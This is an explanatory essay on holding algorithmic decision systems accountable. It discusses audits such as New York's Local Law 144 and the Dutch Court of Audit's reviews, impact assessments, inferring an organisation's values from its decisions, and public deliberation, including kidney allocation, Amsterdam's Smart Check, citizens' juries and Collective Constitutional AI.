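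Institutional oversight would take money and time. A city can share the cost of tests with others that use the same product, but its own staff may work differently, so it cannot rely entirely on shared results. Green would apply the procedure only to high-stakes uses. The EU's difficulties show that even a law with fixed dates can stall while institutions prepare. Delay can also harm people. If the clinic now divides its appointments equally, it prevents 9 admissions per round, while the program would prevent 10. Each round of delay therefore means one more hospital admission, but it also lets South keep 50 appointments that the program would have taken away. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on the question the council is discussing.

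The agency could also dominate the process, because it writes the justification and chooses the experiments. Nurses who know they are taking part in a test may check files more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon. A council could hire someone independent to repeat the tests, but it would still depend on the agency for much of its information. Approval by a public body can also be a weak safeguard, as when Boston's school committee approved the new timetable before families had seen their schools' hours. Green's requirement to publish the report first would help only if people could learn from it what would happen to them.

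Most councillors could not judge whether an experiment with 200 nurses was well designed, but they do not need that skill to decide whether South should keep some appointments. Experts could therefore check the evidence while councillors debate the aims. But people often have to understand the technical work to find the moral choice in it. A councillor who hears that a model is 99 per cent accurate may not think to ask whether it misses every cancer. The experts would have to point out such choices, which would give them some influence over which ones the council noticed.

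A vote gives the council authority to choose the rule, but a majority can still approve an unfair one. If more voters live in North, their councillors may be happy to send every appointment there. Red lines and courts can protect South from the worst outcomes.

Reviewers could still help correct such a choice. Green wants agencies to track overrides after they adopt an algorithm, mainly to detect problems such as racial disparities. The clinic could also ask its nurses to record their reasons for each override. If several nurses kept adding patients with risks between 17 and 20 per cent, and wrote that these patients were too ill to leave alone, the council would have good reason to reconsider the threshold.

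## What does an audit ask, and what does it leave out?

A council that doubts the clinic's own tests can bring in an outside auditor to examine the program against a stated standard. What the council learns depends on that standard. Laws in the United States and Europe now require audits of AI, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that these laws are often vague about what an audit is.

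### Working, legal or defensible

Suppose the clinic's managers have reserved 40 appointments for South. An auditor could run the program and count South's appointments to check whether it works as specified. If South gets only 38 because of a programming error, the managers will want to fix it, whatever they think about fairness.

An auditor could also check the program against the law. If the health authority guaranteed every district 45 appointments, a program that gave South 40 would be illegal even if it worked as designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo this kind of audit for compliance with the act.

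The auditor could also ask whether the specification is defensible. This means asking why the number is 40, why admissions are counted, and what the managers would say to someone who got no appointment. Only these questions are normative. A legal audit comes close to them, because legislators judged what was acceptable when they wrote the law, and a word such as "proportionate" leaves some of that judgement to whoever applies it. But a legal auditor takes the law as given, and a program can meet every legal requirement even if nobody has defended its aim.

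Better record-keeping alone does not close this gap. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates four questions: whether the record of a decision has the required form, whether its entries are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Generic software checks can settle only the first. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were blank. If the clinic's managers wrote "fairness" as their reason for every weight, their record would also pass.

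### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine it every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the main calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group:

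men: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool is exactly at that threshold. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

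When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for relying on measures that do not represent how employers use the tools.

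Missing data can also change the result. Suppose 40 more people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 140 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.71. If all were men, the ratio would rise to 0.93. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that many tools could breach the four-fifths rule.

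Even with better data, the required audit would not test whether a tool's criteria are relevant to the job. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group. So would a tool that scored tone of voice in a recorded interview, if tone did not vary with race or sex. Someone rejected for a warehouse job because of a flat voice could learn from the audit that the tool treats men and women alike, but not why tone of voice should matter for the job. As Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an auditor may examine other features of a tool, but the city's rules do not require it.

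Federal discrimination law can require an employer to show that a selection method is related to the job, but generally only after someone has shown that the method disadvantages a protected group. The coin-tossing tool would never reach that stage. Local Law 144 also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying.

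A narrow audit has some advantages. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, though they might disagree about whether tone of voice matters for warehouse work. A city that wants to compare employers has reason to start with a figure that is easy to calculate. But it's a mistake to treat the ratio as an overall judgment of the tool.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

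The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other says its managers give more weight to interviews. A company can avoid an audit by claiming that people make the decision, even though people often closely follow the recommendations they see.

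Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Withholding an audit could save the employer money, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio well below 0.8 could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more.

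This makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright's team collected, 96 per cent were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups similarly, but employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them, so the figure may depend more on which employers published than on the tools.

More audits appeared later, and by November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it harder to see whether a tool has changed.

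In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to his announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department promised to adopt most of his recommendations (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

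Stricter enforcement should produce more impact ratios, but it will not make anyone explain what a tool is scoring. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since taken up a broader question and orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### The Dutch auditors' wider remit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, or Algemene Rekenkamer, examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), it tested nine government algorithms that were in use and affected many people. It chose algorithms it thought likely to have problems, so the results do not represent Dutch government as a whole.

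The Court's framework includes questions that New York's auditors need not ask. Has the organisation established what the algorithm is for? Does it weigh the risks at set times to check whether the benefits still outweigh the disadvantages? Did the people who use the algorithm help to develop it? The framework also covers bias, privacy and computer security.

Three of the nine algorithms passed. One matches traffic fines to the owners of number plates, another checks the regularity of benefit payments, and the third helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. Of the six that failed, three did so mainly because the organisations could not show that only the right staff had access to the data and code.

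The other three had several faults. The agency responsible for identity documents had bought software to judge passport photographs without clearly agreeing with the supplier how it should work. It did not know which features the software used, so it could not rule out that the software rejected people of some nationalities more often. The police used a system to forecast where and when crime was likely. The system learned from past records, which could reflect heavier policing of some neighbourhoods, but the police did not check it for bias.

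The Court found that most organisations had set a clear purpose but paid less attention to reassessing the risks later. Checking for this reassessment brings its auditors closer to the normative question, because they can discover that nobody has considered whether a system is still worth using. But they don't check whether the organisation's conclusion is right. A police force could meet that part of the framework by stating its purpose clearly, listing the risks every year and deciding each time that they were acceptable.

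The government took the findings seriously but did not switch off any of the algorithms. The minister for digital affairs asked the organisations' own information and privacy officers whether they could responsibly go on using the six algorithms, and accepted their assurances. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". In answers to parliament, the responsible minister asked the police to improve how they record bias checks, according to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Later answers (Tweede Kamer, 2022) disputed the standard the auditors had used. They had tested the police against the EU's general privacy law, although a separate law covers police data. The police had concluded that the separate law did not require the privacy assessment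 they were marked down for omitting.

By contrast, another minister had already stopped a trial of software that looked for misuse of personal care budgets. Its results were promising, but using it nationally would have required a change in the law. The Court pointed out that, as a result of stopping the trial, officials had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organisations reported 433 AI systems, but for more than half of these they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. New York has a similar problem, because employers there decide whether the law applies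 to them.

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has one advantage over a private auditor because it reports to parliament. In May 2026 it examined another police algorithm, iTrechter. The following month, the digital affairs committee published its questions about that year's reports, along with the Court's answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Members of parliament can go on to ask whether the police should have such a system at all, a question outside the Court's framework.

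### Assessments before a system is used

Canada and the EU also want organisations to consider harm in advance. The organisation that plans to use the system carries out these assessments itself, so they are not quite audits.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Then they must notify a regulator of the results. Like the act's rules on human oversight, this duty has been delayed until December 2027.

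A bank that completed the assessment would have to think about people it might otherwise overlook. It would not have to show that its purpose was worth the harm, and Article 27 does not require the regulator's approval to use the system. A conscientious assessor might still consider whether the purpose was worth the harm, because European human rights law generally allows limits on rights only when they are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and judging that requires considering the aim.

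Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire. Officials report, for example, whether a system affects access to rights or services, whether it uses sensitive personal data, and whether people can appeal. Each answer has a weighted score, and the total places the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. Like the clinic's objective, the score covers only the effects that its designers included.

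Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas by risk, which affects how officials process them. They compared the government's published documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found three gaps. The documents describe the system as transparent, but applicants still had to compare their cases to guess at the reasons for decisions. The procedure is formally the same for everyone, but applicants' experiences depend heavily on their nationality and where they apply from. The assessment also does not adequately account for the harm of waiting, even though a long delay can keep a family apart or cause someone to lose a job.

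People who discuss visas on Reddit have probably had more trouble than most applicants, and their discussions cover Canadian immigration in general, so the discussions cannot show how many delays the sorting system caused. They are better evidence that the questionnaire missed a kind of harm, since a few clear cases are enough to show that. The government could add a question about waiting, but it would then need to decide how many points to assign to a month of separation from family.

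### Working out values from decisions

When an organisation has never said what it values, an auditor can try to infer its values from its decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave money to poor households. A programme may rank one household above another because that household will benefit more or because policymakers care more about it, and the ranking alone does not show which. The researchers therefore used machine learning to estimate how much each household benefited, then worked out which weights on different households and outcomes would fit the programme's priorities.

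PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but these households also benefited more from the programme. Once the researchers allowed for that, the priorities implied a lower weight on indigenous households' welfare than on that of other households. For example, suppose a programme ranks two households equally, although the same payment does twice as much good in one as in the other. If it ranks households by weighted benefit, it must be giving half the weight to the household that gains more.

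An auditor could apply the same reasoning to the clinic. Suppose it gives 60 appointments to North and 40 to South, and the auditor assumes that it maximises a score of this form:

(0.10n)^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε) + (0.08s)^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

Here ε (epsilon) is the clinic's inequality aversion. At 0, the clinic cares only about the total number of admissions prevented. The higher ε is, the less weight the clinic gives to further gains in districts where it has already prevented more admissions. A value of 0.5 gives the same allocation as the square-root objective, and as ε approaches 1 the allocation approaches the equal split that logarithms produce.

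1. At the best division, the last bit of capacity adds the same amount to the score in both districts, so 0.10 × (0.10n)^(−ε) = 0.08 × (0.08s)^(−ε).
2. Rearranging gives 0.10 / 0.08 = (0.10n / 0.08s)^ε.
3. With 60 appointments North prevents 6 admissions, and with 40 South prevents 3.2. The equation becomes 1.25 = 1.875^ε.
4. Taking logarithms, ε = ln 1.25 / ln 1.875, which is about 0.355.

The auditor might report that the clinic has a mild aversion to inequality. But the managers would also get 60 and 40 if they reserved 40 appointments for South and maximised the total. They might have reserved those appointments because a contract required it, without any view about inequality. The number 0.355 describes a clinic that would behave like this one in this one case.

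Cases with a different budget would help. If the clinic had 200 appointments, managers with that level of inequality aversion would give North 120 and South 80, while managers with the reservation would give North 160 and South 40. An auditor could see this difference in minutes by running the program with different inputs, but could not see it from past allocations that were all made under the same budget.

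The inference also depends on what the managers believed. If they thought an appointment did equal good in both districts, every division would have seemed to prevent the same number of admissions. They could then have cared only about the total and still chosen 60 and 40, perhaps for convenience.

Correctly inferring the clinic's values would not justify them, but it could start a debate that would not otherwise happen. Officials who believed they were favouring indigenous households would have to explain why their priorities implied the opposite, or dispute the estimates of who benefited.

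### Do audits lend approval?

Critics worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make a bad system look respectable. The warehouse's voice-scoring tool could have an excellent impact ratio, and its seller could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had examined it. Readers might think the audit had shown more than it did. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although the law has never required that.

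The problem is worse if the system should not exist. Auditors who help a police force remove errors from a surveillance system may make the system harder to oppose, because opponents can no longer point to the errors. Green made a similar argument about human reviewers.

A defender of audits can reply that people need facts to challenge a system, and that audits can supply them. Researchers needed access to the records to show that the health-cost score ranked Black patients too low. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions. In the 120 that had been resolved, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 per cent), while those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11.

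These figures exaggerate what access does, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence. Stewart also classified all the cases alone and counted borderline challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which would tend to put strong cases in that group. Even with full access, challengers lost six cases against online platforms because US law protects platforms from that kind of liability.

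In one successful case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected older applicants. A single rejected applicant would have had trouble proving this, but the pattern was visible across many applications. A Local Law 144 audit would not have tested for this bias, because the law does not cover age.

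So the reply succeeds only for audits that produce the relevant facts and let critics see them. An impact ratio for race would help someone who suspects racial discrimination, but not someone who thinks employers shouldn't score voices at all. That person needs to know what the tool measures and why the employer chose it. A city could require employers to publish both, and require auditors to state what they had not examined. Some companies would surely still try to advertise a narrow audit as general approval, but these rules would make that harder.

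### Who will set the standard for AI companies?

The largest AI developers are about to face the same choice of standard. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before knowing what the auditors will check.

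The auditors could check whether each company follows its own safety procedures. This would be useful, but each company would still decide how strict its procedures are. Once the government's minimum standards exist, the auditors could apply those instead, and they would be the same for all six companies. But a standard for internal controls covers how a company manages risk, not which risks it is entitled to impose on other people. Even if an auditor found that a company had carried out every required test before releasing a model, the people bearing the risk might still want to know who had agreed to it on their behalf.

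## What can public deliberation add?

An auditor can report that a system meets a standard, but cannot accept its risks on behalf of the people who bear them. Those people could speak for themselves in a public deliberation. In this kind of discussion, affected people or citizens offer evidence and reasons, and the organisers intend the discussion to shape a decision.

If the clinic held a public deliberation, a resident of South might mention that the bus to the nearest other doctor stopped running last year, which no hospital record shows. Another might raise a consideration the managers had overlooked, for example that South's taxes helped to build the clinic. After hearing the same facts and arguments, people might still disagree about reserving a share for South, since public reason allows both positions and the options may be incommensurable. Somebody then has to choose, and the residents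 of the two districts have a better claim to make that choice than a programmer does.

Volunteers who meet to deliberate have no authority to bind the rest of the public unless a law or an elected body gives it to them.

A poll would be cheaper than deliberation, but it records the opinions people already have, and they may change their minds when they hear what a choice would do to someone else. OPTN (2022), a report from the US organ transplant network, describes an exercise in which 431 people compared pairs of patient profiles to show what they thought should count most in allocating kidneys. The kidney committee can learn from the results what people prefer, but participants did not have to answer each other's objections. Consultation can also come too late, as in Boston, where families first saw their schools' new hours after the school committee had voted.

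### Maximising years of life

Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) is the fullest account of people deliberating about an algorithm. Between 2004 and 2014, patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials in the United States rewrote the rules that match kidneys from dead donors with people on the national waiting list. The old rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had been on the list. A kidney that might have worked for decades could therefore go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient could need another transplant because the first kidney soon failed.

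The network's first idea was to rank patients by "life years from transplant", or LYFT. OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) explains that LYFT compares how long a patient can expect to live with a particular kidney and how long on dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood. In an invented example, a 25-year-old who would live 40 more years with the kidney and 15 without it gains 25 years. A 60-year-old who would live 15 more years with it and 8 without it gains 7. A rule that maximised total years gained would give the kidney to the younger patient, much as the clinic's program gives every appointment to North.

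In February 2007 hundreds of people discussed the idea at an airport hotel in Dallas. Robinson described the meeting in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published under the book's title. Analysts from a body that audits the transplant system but does not run it had charted who would receive kidneys under LYFT. The share going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, while the share for people in their fifties would fall by about half.

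One speaker, Clive Grawe, was a 54-year-old traffic engineer with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that damages the kidneys over decades. He ran marathons and had looked after himself, and he argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney when he was younger. The analysts had already calculated the plan's effects on people his age, so he told them little about those, but he gave the meeting a reason to oppose the plan that nobody could have found in the chart.

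Others wanted the network to put total benefit first. The American Society of Nephrology, which represents more than 12,000 kidney specialists and scientists, later told the network that its foremost concern was getting the "maximum benefit to society" from the available kidneys.

### From life-years to a compromise

Robinson and the official documents give different reasons why LYFT failed. According to OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, people found LYFT too complex because a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next. Robinson attributes much of the failure to patients who called it unfair. Both explanations could be true. The committee wrote in 2013 that access for older patients had been a particular concern throughout, which supports Robinson's explanation.

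In 2011, the committee next proposed giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. This would have kept each age group's chances roughly the same while sending younger kidneys to younger people, and it was kinder to older people than LYFT. But Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government thought the plan violated the Age Discrimination Act, and the committee dropped it after taking legal advice.

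After more than 50 simulations, the committee proposed a narrower rule. The 20% of adult patients expected to live longest after a transplant would get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. Most other kidneys would go mainly by waiting time. Children, previous organ donors, and patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney would get extra priority.

The committee predicted survival with a score that used only age, diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis. For a patient aged 25 or over without diabetes, the formula is:

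score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if the patient has had a transplant + 0.130 if the patient is not on dialysis

A lower score means longer expected survival. A 50-year-old who is not on dialysis and has never had a transplant scores 0.047 × 25 + 0.130, or about 1.31. A 25-year-old with two years on dialysis and one earlier transplant scores 0.315 × ln 3 + 0.398, or about 0.74. Both would be in the top fifth for expected survival.

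In OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013), the committee used cases like these to show that the rule had no hard age limit, but its own analysis found nobody over 54 in the top fifth. The rule was easier to defend in law because age had become one medical factor among several, yet someone of 60 still had no realistic chance of priority for the best kidneys.

### What the public changed

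The committee received 225 comments on this proposal through its website, 121 in favour and 96 against. Among the opponents, 43 worried about older patients, and 29 mentioned people with polycystic kidney disease.

In reply, the committee compared its rule with the most aggressive option it had simulated, which combined LYFT with sharing kidneys across the whole country. That option would have given 10 per cent of transplants to people over 50, who made up 63 per cent of the waiting list. The proposed rule would give them 52 per cent but achieve only about a quarter of the life-years. Some of this loss came from not sharing kidneys nationally, so the comparison overstates how many life-years are lost by giving older patients more transplants. The committee called the result a fair compromise.

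The committee refused to adjust the score for polycystic kidney disease, and projected that patients aged 50 to 64 with the disease would receive 412 transplants a year, down from 475 in 2010. The comments did change smaller things. The committee had wanted every patient to state the lowest quality of kidney they would accept, but after the comments it required special consent only for the kidneys most likely to fail. People who objected to LYFT in 2007 had much more influence than those who commented in 2012, when the committee had already settled the main structure.

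The new system, which began in late 2014, also counted waiting time from a patient's first day of dialysis, even if a doctor added them to the list years later. The old rule had favoured patients with good access to specialists, and these patients were more often white. Robinson told the panel that transplant rates for listed patients of different races moved closer together after the change, although several other rules changed at the same time.

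Critics of participation say that organisations use it as decoration. Even in the transplant case, the head of the non-profit that ran the system compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall, in an email that later became public. Robinson replies, in the discussion published by Hendrix, that the experts wanted to maximise total benefit but ended up with something very different, and that some of them are still angry about it. Comparing the experts' original aim with the result is a good test of whether participation had an effect, and many consultations would fail it.

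Robinson also found that people taking part gradually influenced each other's views about what would be fair, whereas he had expected public input to be like a raw material for officials to mine. This mutual influence depended on analysts who drew graphs and wrote plain-language summaries, and on data scientists who were willing to say that a seemingly technical choice was a moral one that a wider group should make.

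The process was also slow. The committee estimated that its 2012 proposal would add 8,380 years of life annually. If that estimate was right, people lost about that many years of life for each further year of discussion.

### Who and what the discussion missed

The organisers did not recruit participants systematically. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another activist heard because his kidney doctor was on the policy committee. Anyone could attend, but attending meant giving up a day and travelling to a hotel, perhaps in another state. People who might have benefited from a transplant but had never got onto the waiting list were even less likely to come.

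The best defence of such a group is that an unrepresentative person can still make a good argument. Grawe's complaint would have been just as strong if he had been the only patient in the room. But this defence applies only to objections that someone present thinks of, and an organiser cannot know which ones are missing.

The debate hardly covered geography, for example. Fixed territories determined who was offered a kidney first, and according to Stanford HAI, waiting times could be up to 20 times longer in one territory than in another. Wealthier patients could join lists in several places. The pressure to change this came from a 2017 lawsuit by Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung. If one had become available just across the border in New Jersey, it would have gone to a less ill person. A court acted within days, and the network later replaced the territories with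 circles around the donor's hospital. Robinson concludes that people can have knowledge and a place in the discussion without having power.

Another problem was that race affected when patients could start building up waiting time. A patient who was not yet on dialysis could start once an estimate of kidney function fell to 20 millilitres per minute, but a widely used formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 per cent. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 therefore scored about 20.9 and could not yet start. When the committee discussed this threshold in 2013, the reasons it recorded concerned incentives to join the list early and gaps in the data. In 2022 the network stopped hospitals from using race-based formulas for this purpose, and the following year it told them to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

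The network is now working on a single score for each patient to replace the separate categories. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* says people will be able to see how much weight each attribute carries. That would make the weights easier to argue about, but it would not have revealed a bias in how hospitals measured one of the attributes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

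The patients in Dallas accepted that somebody had to allocate kidneys, whereas the people affected by an algorithm in Amsterdam objected to its use at all.

Amsterdam's welfare department developed Smart Check to select benefit applications for its staff to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Guo and colleagues (2025) described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

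The city had followed much of the usual advice on responsible AI. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists three assessments of the system, covering data protection, human rights and ethics. When tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, the developers reweighted the training data to reduce the difference.

The city also presented the project to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. The council objected to the project itself. Reweighting the data could not answer that objection, because making the scores more equal does not settle whether a city should score people who ask for help.

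The city nevertheless tried the model on live applications. Officials found in this pilot that Smart Check was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the story. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, some biases remained, including one against women, and this led the city to scrap the system. Its end date in the register is September 2023.

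It seems clear that the test results, rather than the council's objection, stopped Smart Check. The council may still have had some effect, since a city whose own advisers have objected in public has more reason to publish a bad result and act on it. But if the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have used the model and left the council's question unanswered.

Officials might reply that an advisory council should not have a veto, because taxpayers also have an interest in preventing fraud and the city's elected politicians answer to everyone. That is a fair point about who decides, but the politicians could have voted on the council's objection before paying for development and the pilot. If they had disagreed, they could have explained why investigating applicants this way was acceptable even if the model worked.

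### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury avoids haphazard recruitment by selecting a small group of people who resemble the population. The group hears evidence for several days before answering a question about policy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British juries that considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the systems less accurate.

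The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants, matching the English population as closely as they could on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched jurors' existing opinions about automated decisions to the results of a national survey. Each juror received £500 for five days plus £25 in expenses, which makes it easier for people who could not afford a week without pay to take part. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

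The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for one side. They then compared three imaginary systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. After discussing each of four situations in small groups, the jurors voted in secret:

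| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys with patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a stroke patient mainly needed the right diagnosis quickly. On kidney transplants, one group wrote that a lottery winner only needs to know that they have won, "not which order the balls come up". This makes sense for the person who gets the kidney, but someone who has waited years might want to know why it went to another patient. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors valued explanations because people could learn from them and because they would make biased decisions easier to find and challenge.

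The votes are good evidence that informed people do not want the same rule everywhere. They are weaker evidence of how much accuracy people would give up, since the organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. In criminal justice, the trade-off may not exist, because a simple linear predictor was as accurate as COMPAS. The choice of witnesses could also have affected the results. For the medical situations, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and someone who supported people after strokes. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems, but not from rejected applicants or defendants.

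A jury of 18 people is also small, and another jury may reach a different result. On recruitment, Manchester's jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B, although both juries had the same materials and facilitators. With only one jury, the organisers would have reported either a three-way tie or a large majority for System B.

A larger panel would give more stable results but leave each person less time to speak. A sponsor could instead hold several juries and treat only the results they share as a guide to informed opinion. Here, both juries strongly preferred accuracy in medicine. The UK's information regulator, which helped to commission the juries, used the findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, which advises organisations to consider the context and the effect on those affected.

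### Writing rules for a chatbot

A jury can discuss four situations, but a chatbot answers questions on almost anything, so AI companies have asked the public about general rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to train a language model on principles from the public.

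The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because the recruitment company did not track it. Participants used a website called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests the training method could not carry out, which left 275.

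The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

Suppose the first group has 700 people and the second has 300, and 95 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second agree with a statement. Overall, 78.5 per cent of people agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the public's list of principles, or constitution, scored about 0.72. Neither group's share can be more than 1, so a statement needed the agreement of at least about 72 per cent of each group to be included.

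*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large group cannot impose a principle that a smaller group mostly rejects. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies from their votes. Suppose disabled people make up 5 per cent of each of two groups, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the statement goes in. The method can also leave out a protection that a minority needs if one group does not care about it.

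About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in the one Anthropic was then using. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

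These are real differences, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. This is a serious omission, because most people can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but it is harder to agree on what it should tell someone whose business plan is hopeless. Participants could vote on each other's statements but not argue about them, so the process was more like a poll with questions written by the public than the debate over kidneys. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

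For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, rank four possible answers to each prompt and explain their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and the participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate public support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

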